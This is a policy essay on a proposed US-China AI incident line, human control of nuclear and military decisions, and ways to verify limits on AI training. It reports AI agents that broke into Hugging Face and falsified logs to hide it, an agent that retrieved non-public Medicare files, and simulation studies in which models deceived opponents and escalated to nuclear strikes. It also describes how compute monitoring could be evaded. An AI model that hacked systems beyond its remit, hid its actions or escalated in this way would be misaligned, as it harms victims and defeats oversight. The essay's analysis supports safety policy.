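| Both review what happened | The SI Dialogue could do this | Corrections, reviews and publication |

### Two accidents in the summer of 2026

On 11 July, OpenAI agents in a safety exercise began breaking into Hugging Face. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not know it was responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when the company traced it to its own agents, according to its August incident report.

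The Medicare breach was less dramatic but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's national health insurance. The agent retrieved non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

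OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach on 18 June (or 83 days by the Australian calendar, where it was already 19 June). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
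| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security staff saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From then until they confirmed the flaw | 4 days |
| From confirmation until the prime minister's office heard | 4 days |

OpenAI had used an address meant for security tips from the public, which partly explains the 36 hours. But the first two delays account for nine-tenths of the total delay, and a line between governments would not have shortened either. The United States and Australia are close allies with plenty of ways to reach each other.

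A reporting deadline would have helped somewhat. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour rule like New York's, and American officials had passed on its report at once, Canberra would have heard by 15 August. That is still 57 days after the breach, because OpenAI didn't notice it until the company reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Otherwise, it might never have found the breach.

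### If the victim had been a Chinese hospital

Suppose the agent had instead got into a hospital in Chengdu on 18 June and disabled its patient records. The hospital would have noticed the same day and would probably have had four hours to tell the provincial regulator. Investigators might have traced the intrusion to servers in the United States, and they could have mistaken a runaway test at an American company for an operation by American spies.

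Beijing could then have used the new line to ask whether Washington was responsible. American officials would have checked with their agencies and replied, truthfully, that they knew nothing about it. In August OpenAI would have found the intrusion in its records, and Washington would have had to explain why its denial was wrong. Beijing might well have concluded that Washington had lied, especially if patients had died.

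It would have been better for Washington to answer in June that it didn't know yet and was asking the companies. For that answer to be useful, officials need the power to make companies search their records quickly. The line should therefore be used for questions as well as warnings. OpenAI identified its agents within four days of Hugging Face's disclosure but took weeks to find the Medicare breach, which nobody had complained about. The comparison is rough because the attack on Hugging Face was also much larger.

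Beijing could also deny an incident in good faith, because a Chinese laboratory can test agents for months before it files anything with the CAC.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agree that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they don't think the governments should wait for it to improve. They point out that the channel will take time to build too. They are probably right, as long as neither government takes a lack of reports to mean that nothing happened.

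### Which incidents to report

Three experts gave VOA different ideas of what should trigger a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly.

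| Proposal | Hugging Face | The Medicare files, had they been Chinese | An agent shuts down a Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Chan: serious harm | Probably no warning | No warning | Warn |
| Sisson: tell the leaders | No | No | Possibly |

An engineer can apply Triolo's threshold before anyone knows how much damage the agent has done. But it could produce a lot of messages. OpenAI disclosed six more overseas incidents in one week of September, and on a literal reading Washington would also have to tell Beijing whenever an American company's agent broke into another American company. The governments could narrow the threshold to agents that have reached systems in the other country or that nobody has yet stopped.

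Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but some would come too late, because officials usually learn how serious the harm is well after a warning would have been most useful. Elmgren and Koh set an even higher threshold, defining an incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Neither of the summer's accidents clearly meets that definition. Elmgren and Koh would have the two governments routinely exchange information on lesser matters, which would also give the staff practice in using the line.

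That separation follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In slides on the NIST website, the forum distinguishes sharing information about weaknesses, which can happen at any time, from reporting and responding to a particular incident.

### Grades instead of red lines

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, argues for graded levels of response instead of fixed red lines. A red line works best for an act that everyone recognizes at once. AI accidents often start as a puzzling entry in a server log, and a government that has promised a strong response whenever a red line is crossed has to decide early, on poor evidence, whether that has happened. With graded levels, it can begin with a technical question and involve more senior people as the facts come in.

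Red lines also have support in China. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to define red lines for national security and recognize each other's. Xiao also endorses Sisson's idea of starting with a hierarchy of risks. The two approaches can be combined by setting red lines for a few acts, such as interfering with nuclear command, and grading everything else.

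Triolo's, Chan's and Sisson's proposals can also be combined, with each covering a different level of severity. Reports of unauthorized access could go to technical staff, reports of serious harm to ministers, and reports of a threat to nuclear command to the two countries' leaders.

The governments would have to write a new scale, because the Chinese guide also grades political content. AI Safety in China reports that the guide's examples for the highest grade include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A shared scale should cover only what AI systems do.

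Officials also tend to grade incidents too low at first. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and four days later the matter had reached the prime minister's office. Japan initially rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on the seven-level scale that nuclear regulators have had since 1990, and raised it to level 7 a month later. The receiving government should therefore be able to raise an incident's grade by itself, and neither government should be able to lower it without the other's consent.

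### What the nuclear accident convention teaches

Governments have already agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to warn other countries at once if a release of radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send updates. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

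The convention has two features worth copying. It requires a warning only when an accident could affect other countries, so a government can keep quiet about minor domestic faults. It is also written with the expectation that the first message will be incomplete. Elmgren and Koh want the AI line to be voluntary, which would make it easier to agree on. But governments are most tempted to stay silent about embarrassing accidents, and a voluntary line would let them do so even when the other country most needs a warning. The two governments could start with a voluntary line and make warnings compulsory for a short list of cases once both have domestic reporting laws.

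However, governments license nuclear reactors and know where they all are, while neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable list of AI agents, many of which run inside private companies. The Swedes could also detect Chernobyl's radiation from more than a thousand kilometres away. An AI accident may leave no traces outside the victim's computers, and the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify even the traces there. A convention on AI accidents would therefore depend much more on what companies record and admit.

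### Staffing the line

Bessent and He Lifeng can't be expected to interpret server logs themselves or be available at all hours. Triolo thinks the line would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with support from CAISI. State already hosts the American centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia, and CAISI knows the laboratories. On the Chinese side, they would pair the Foreign Ministry with the CAC, or let the CAC lead so that messages reach technical people sooner. They favour civilian hosts because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. The plan is sensible, but CAISI has a small budget and may struggle to support a line that needs staff around the clock.

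In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger body with subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. It would write shared definitions, exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. They model it on regular talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea. Those talks have continued since 1998, though China cancelled a round in 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

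### The message

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. In June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which was working by the end of August. The line was nicknamed the "red telephone," but it was a telegraph line that carried coded text.

Text is an even better choice now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. A written message also gives translators time to work and leaves a record. To authenticate messages on the Moscow line, each government supplied the other with tapes of random characters for decoding them, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods. Operators sent test messages every hour. Washington and Beijing could exchange codes in person just as easily, and keep a second route in case an attack disables the first.

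The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. A government could use an AI warning in a similar way, to explain an alarming event before the other government misreads it. But Johnson commanded those aircraft and knew where they were going, whereas a president might know much less about a company's AI agents and might not be able to promise that they had stopped.

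### The duty to answer

The record of US calls to Beijing is discouraging. Elmgren and Koh write that China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Calls on the separate line between the two defence ministries also require 48 hours' notice.

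The equipment worked in these cases, so a better line would not have changed the outcome. Chinese officials were unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 they withheld contact to show displeasure. The AI line could avoid part of this problem by separating the acknowledgement of a message from the political reply, which could come later. A duty officer could confirm within, say, an hour that the message had arrived and that engineers were looking at it, without accepting blame or asking a superior's permission.

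An AI accident should also give Beijing more reason to answer a call than the earlier crises did. In 2001 Washington wanted its crew and aircraft back, and Beijing could gain by making it wait. If an American AI agent were out of control in a Chinese hospital, the caller might know how to stop it, and ignoring the call would hurt Chinese patients. Beijing would have less reason to answer if the caller were only asking a question, or if Beijing suspected that the accident was really an attack.

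A government could use the line to disguise an attack as an accident. The best protection is to judge a warning by what the government does along with it. A government that gives notice before the victim complains, identifies the company and helps shut the agent down gives up most of what an attacker would want. A denial after the event, without any of these steps, deserves much less trust.

### Secrets and corrections

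Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even when relations are tense, and that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is difficult because a useful warning may describe an unrepaired flaw in software that both countries use. Since 2021 China has required companies that make network products to report such flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese hackers exploit the reports. Chinese officials have similar worries about the National Security Agency.

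The first message could leave out most of this. It should identify the affected system, when the trouble began, whether the agent is still active and whom to call. If the victim needs details of the flaw to protect itself, technical staff could send them separately and tell the software's maker at the same time so that it can start repairing the flaw. Companies would have to share some facts about an unreleased model's behaviour, but not its weights or how they trained it.

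The Medicare case shows why the governments should also plan for corrections. On 10 September, OpenAI reported by email that it had no evidence the agent had obtained credentials, and Services Australia repeated this to its minister eight days later. OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised account listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. To a rival government, such a correction could look like proof that the first account was a lie. Every first message should therefore mark which facts are confirmed and give a time for the next update.

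The risk of error isn't a good reason to delay reporting an incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that he supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

Sometimes neither government will be able to contain an incident. OpenAI could stop its own agents because they ran on computers it controlled. If a criminal in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model, neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can switch it off, though either could still share what it knew about the model. And if the next victim is another country, as Australia was, a channel between Washington and Beijing will help only if the two governments agree to forward warnings.

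### Is the line only for show?

A sceptic could object that a hotline lets leaders announce progress while their companies carry on as before. Trump agreed to the alert system in September and said around the same time that he was reluctant to add guardrails. A hotline would not have prevented either of the summer's accidents, and officials may cite it when someone asks for stricter rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

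The line can reduce the risk that one government mistakes the other country's accident for an attack and retaliates, although the objection is correct that it doesn't make any AI system safer. A September commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, used the Hugging Face case to argue that regular communication had become more vital. The line also costs little, so preventing even one serious mistake in several decades would justify it.

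False comfort is a risk, but the governments can limit it by showing the public whether the channel works. They could hold unannounced drills and publish how long each side took to answer, without revealing anything about actual incidents. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, has called for the two countries to notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. American officials who rehearsed the Chengdu case would quickly learn which companies they had no way of questioning. In Miami, Trump and Xi could name the two host agencies, set a deadline for acknowledging messages and fix the date of the first drill. If they can't agree on even these steps, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

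## Human control of military and nuclear decisions

An incident line helps only if someone has time to read the message before acting. In a military crisis, a commander may have only a few minutes, and the software that raises the alarm may also recommend the response. American and Chinese leaders have therefore twice endorsed keeping people in charge of the gravest decisions, which is a simpler protection.

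### From Lima to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi made the first statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two governments had never made this statement before.

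The American text also urged prudence in developing military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omitted this statement from *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) but included it in a spokesperson's separate account from the same day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments therefore published both points, though Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow.

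The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers far more decisions, but there is much less evidence for it. The evidence comes from Bessent, who gave CNBC two versions of the understanding in one sentence, Reuters reported. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House had not answered a request for more detail when *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported on the interview.

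| Statement | Known from | Decisions covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Both governments' texts | Use of nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Shenzhen, 2026, first version | Bessent | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | Human involvement |
| Shenzhen, 2026, second version | Bessent | "Major military actions" | AI must not be autonomous |
| Shenzhen, 2026, Xi's remarks | Xinhua | None named | AI always under human control |

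Bessent's first version would cover a patrol boat's decision to fire a warning shot, but his second probably wouldn't. He didn't define "major" or "involved". Involvement is also weaker than control, since an officer who only passes on a machine's order is still involved.

Xinhua's wording, as Global Times relayed it, doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so the phrase is poor evidence that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, because leaders often agree on things that neither government writes down. But if a dispute arose, American officials would have no Chinese text to cite.

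The governments could have put it in writing the same day, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). AI is not among the four points listed in Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* mentions a three-way pledge to cooperate on AI, but the other two accounts don't, so it is safer to assume that the declaration has no AI commitment.

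### Where AI enters the decision

Suppose an American destroyer is monitoring a crowded stretch of sea near Taiwan. Software first sorts the radar and camera signals and discards those it classifies as birds or fishing boats (sensing). It then estimates whether the remaining objects are attacking (warning). It ranks those that appear to be by how dangerous they look (target selection) and proposes which to shoot down and with what (recommendation). Finally, either an officer presses a button or the ship fires automatically (release).

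Most public argument is about weapon release, the step where it is easiest to say whether a person made the decision. But an earlier error can determine the result. If the software has mistaken a fishing boat for an attacker, the officer deciding whether to fire sees a hostile symbol and a countdown. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Voice of America that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

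There are still good reasons to use the software. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI can take in more data than people can and process it faster, but that acting quickly and without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis. Fear sometimes makes an officer hesitate when there is good reason to.

### Two minutes to decide

The problem is worst with missile warnings. Suppose a Chinese satellite detects heat from several points in the Pacific during a crisis over Taiwan. AI software compares this with radar data and recent submarine movements, and reports that American missiles will hit China's missile silos 15 minutes after launch.

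The software takes two minutes to reach that conclusion. Duty officers spend three minutes checking it and five more getting the leaders on a secure line. If silo crews need three minutes to launch before the first missile lands, the leaders have two minutes to decide. These times are illustrative, but Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have only six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

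A person would make this decision, as the Lima statement requires. But the leaders would know almost nothing about the attack except what the software had concluded.

They could also easily misunderstand how reliable it was. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *h* the share of real attacks that the software detects, and *f* the chance that it reports an attack on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

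P = h × a / [h × a + f × (1 − a)].

Suppose software detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack might be one in 10 million, an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 10,000, that figure rises to about 50 per cent. A leader told only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" would not know how likely an alarm is to be real in either case.

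Human checks help only if people carry them out, which a rule requiring human involvement does not ensure. An officer who examined every alarm and caught 90 per cent of the false ones would make the system much safer. If the same officer properly examined only one alarm in ten and trusted the software on the rest, the check would catch only 9 per cent of the false alarms.

In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Ground radar detected nothing, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could doubt the system because he knew it was new and could compare its report with another source. An officer who receives a single probability from software that has already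 combined all the sensor data has much less information for judging whether a warning is false.

AI could also make such decisions safer. Better software might recognize the sunlight, or save the duty officers two minutes that leaders could use to ask questions. Leaders could gain far more time by planning to wait until after an impact, if they were confident that enough of their weapons would survive. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first suits such a plan. But Asia Financial reported that the Pentagon has estimated China will probably have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness. When weapons can launch quickly, leaders can act on a warning and face pressure to do so.

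### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike missile-warning software, which classifies signals, a language model could advise on how to respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises spanning more than 300 turns. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all three models deceived their opponents, reasoned about what those opponents were thinking, and readily crossed nuclear thresholds.

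Earlier experiments had similar results. In one from 2024, five models chose each move in a simulated 14-day crisis from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study compared language models with national security experts in crises between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers considerably.

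These results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but they don't show how likely a model in real use would be to start a war. The models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and the strategy books and thrillers in their training data are full of crises that escalate. An army might also give a model different instructions. Payne ran every simulation in English, and the study that summarizes his work raises the question of whether another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. The three models he used are older than the best ones now available.

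*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the models were most aggressive when they played the United States. A defence ministry that wants AI advice should therefore test the exact model and instructions it plans to use, and repeat the test after every update.

### What each country allows

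American policy permits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

The nuclear policy is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers warnings of an attack as well as the launch, while the Lima statement doesn't clearly cover warnings.

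The Trump administration wants more autonomy in conventional war. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them.

China sounds more restrictive, but it defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. At United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if no person was involved at any point in its operation and no one could stop it once it had started, so adding a working off switch could take a weapon outside the ban.

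Chinese military writers expect a shift to "intelligentized" warfare, in which the side with better AI decides and acts faster. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI to speed up its decisions for this reason. But the Communist Party has its own reason for caution, because it has always insisted on commanding the army, and weapons that fire without a human decision would weaken that command.

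So neither country's policy rules out the weapons that the other fears most in a fight over Taiwan, such as swarms of drones that keep attacking after they lose their radio links. The two policies are much closer on nuclear weapons, where neither government has an obvious reason to give up human control.

### Military talks that could carry a rule

The dialogue led by Bessent and He Lifeng is part of the trade negotiations, and the planned incident line would carry mainly civilian warnings. Talks on a rule for armed forces need to include the people who run them. The two militaries have been talking more often, but published accounts don't show them discussing AI.

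The US-China Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA discussed extra channels for use in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but China counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* described the group as new in October 2020, so it has evidently missed several years.

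A second set of talks, on safety at sea, took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks would be a good place to agree on a rule for drones. Each navy could promise, for example, that when its uncrewed vessels are near the other's ships, the other's crews will be able to reach a human operator by radio.

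The most promising way to establish a broader rule is through a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible". In November they were still working to finalize the text, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Beijing appears to want to finish it. The delay seems to come mostly from Washington, where the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what the memorandum should cover, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by UDN.

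A Chinese analyst cited by UDN said the existing groups deal only with incidents such as a close pass between aircraft. They are too junior, the analyst said, to handle a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. One of the newspaper's sources, whom Interfax also quoted, said the two countries still lack a permanent system for managing crises at the highest level. But senior commanders have begun to meet again. In September, after a two-year gap, General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region.

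### A promise the other side could check

The Shenzhen understanding would need much more detail before either government could tell whether the other was keeping it. In the memorandum, the two governments could start with nuclear weapons and answer a few basic questions.

| Question | Possible answer | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Any nuclear launch, and any strike on the other's nuclear forces or warning satellites | The published rule |
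| Who decides? | A named office-holder, with no delegation to software | Staffed command posts and joint exercises |
| On what evidence? | At least two kinds of sensor, shown separately from the AI's conclusion | A demonstration with invented data |
| What if nobody answers? | The system does not launch | A demonstration, though not proof |
| What records remain? | Sealed logs of the warning and the human decision | The relevant extract after a serious incident |

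The second question matters because a person can be involved in name only. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case a nuclear attack killed its leaders. If the system was switched on, lost contact with the high command and detected nuclear explosions, it gave a few officers in a bunker the authority to launch everything that was left. Perimeter would have passed Bessent's test because people were involved, but it might have failed the Lima test, depending on whether officers following a machine's signal count as being in control.

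The obvious objection is that inspectors cannot verify limits set in software. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with a different setting. An inspector who read the code would not know about later updates, and no navy would let a rival read it because the code would reveal how to defeat the weapon. Demonstrations and logs are also weak evidence, because a government can stage a demonstration or edit a log.

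This objection is nearly decisive for drones in wartime. When jamming cuts the radio links, the side that lets its drones choose their own targets may win the battle, so governments would probably break a promise not to do so when it mattered most. The objection is much weaker for nuclear launches. A government that secretly let software launch its missiles would gain little and would risk the software starting a war. A nuclear rule would be worth having even without intrusive inspections, because it would mostly require each government to do what it already has reason to do, and would give generals on both sides a written standard to cite when someone proposes a faster system. Rules for drones could sensibly start with peacetime encounters at sea, where a captain can radio the other side's operator and find out whether anyone answers.

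## How limits on AI development could be verified

A limit on training AI should be easier to check than a software setting in a drone, because a company needs thousands of specialized chips and months of electricity to train a frontier model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) based a verification plan on this fact, and later proposals have largely followed it. Under the plan, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced the snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

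What an inspector needs to find out depends on what the two governments agree to limit.

| Limit on | What an inspector would need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | How much compute went into each model, at every stage and site | Companies can split a run or call it something else |
| Data-centre size | How many chips each site holds, and whether there are other sites | Hidden sites |
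| AI research done by AI | Which models do the research, how much compute they use, and whether people approve their experiments | Research looks like ordinary programming |
| Deployment | Which model is running, for whom, and with what safeguards | Private use, and copies people have already downloaded |

Limits on data-centre size are the easiest to check, but a large data centre isn't dangerous in itself. A limit on automated AI development, the one that worries developers most, is much harder to check. In July 2026 leading figures from the major American developers asked their government to support tools for pacing such development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds these tools. Amodo suggests checking narrower claims, such as that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests. An inspector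 could confirm that without deciding what counts as research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four checks: whether a company's account of its computing is true, whether the work it describes follows the rules, whether its known data centres are doing any other work, and whether it has hidden data centres. A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks. For example, if an inspector had a 95 per cent chance of spotting false records but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the cheat would build a hidden site.

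### The main methods

| Method | What it shows | How it fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites and their electricity use | Small or disguised sites look ordinary | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip registers and location checks | Who has the chips and roughly where | Old and smuggled chips, stolen chip identities | Could start with new chips |
| On-chip records | Which jobs a chip ran | The owner may break the chip's security | Strong versions don't exist yet |
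| Network monitoring | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a site | Disguised traffic, unmonitored sites | Prototypes |
| Recomputing declared training | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Invented records, undeclared work | Pilots |
| Inspections | What is physically inside a site | Changes between visits, unknown sites | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Usable now, but reliability is uncertain |

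Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size can fit into 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small need rows of cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to identify. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

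The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have identified 137 of them. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to get these records, and a data centre with its own generators may not use a utility.

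A government could hide a site underground, inside a factory or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether underwater centres could be built at the scale frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build such centres, so a government that hired one of these companies would create witnesses to the project.

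Advanced chips are harder to make in secret than buildings, because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and only three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Governments could therefore register each new chip at the factory and keep it subject to random checks until its owner scraps it. This would miss the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced.

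A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a computer whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A check from Singapore could show that a chip was not in China, but not what the chip was doing or for whom. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake the answer from another machine.

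### Looking inside a data centre

On-chip records would be the most direct way to see what a chip was used for. Security features would let a chip start only with approved software, which would then sign a record of the model, code and data used in each job. But the people being monitored would have the chips and could try to tamper with them. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust records from chips designed by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

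Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices on the cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes taps that turn the passing data into short codes called hashes, which change if even one bit of the data changes. The inspector gets only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must produce the matching data inside a sealed computer room. Machines there repeat the computation and output only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

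Random checks can detect even a small amount of falsification. If a company falsified 1 per cent of its records, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, though the inspector would still have to recognize it as false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler design that monitors only the link between a cluster of chips and the outside world. It does not cover hidden data centres, which would require other methods.

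Recomputation works best when a developer has saved copies of its model at regular intervals. The inspector takes one copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next copy. Two runs of the same training can differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to allow a margin of error. A dishonest developer can try to hide violations within that margin, or might invent a training history that passes the test. Even a perfect match doesn't show what else the chips were doing, so the inspector would also need power meters or network taps.

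Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who publish both failures and successes. Both companies would benefit if governments bought these tools, so their post is weak evidence that the work will succeed, though it is good evidence that the work has begun.

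Inspectors could visit known sites to count chips, check seals and compare the wiring with the plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

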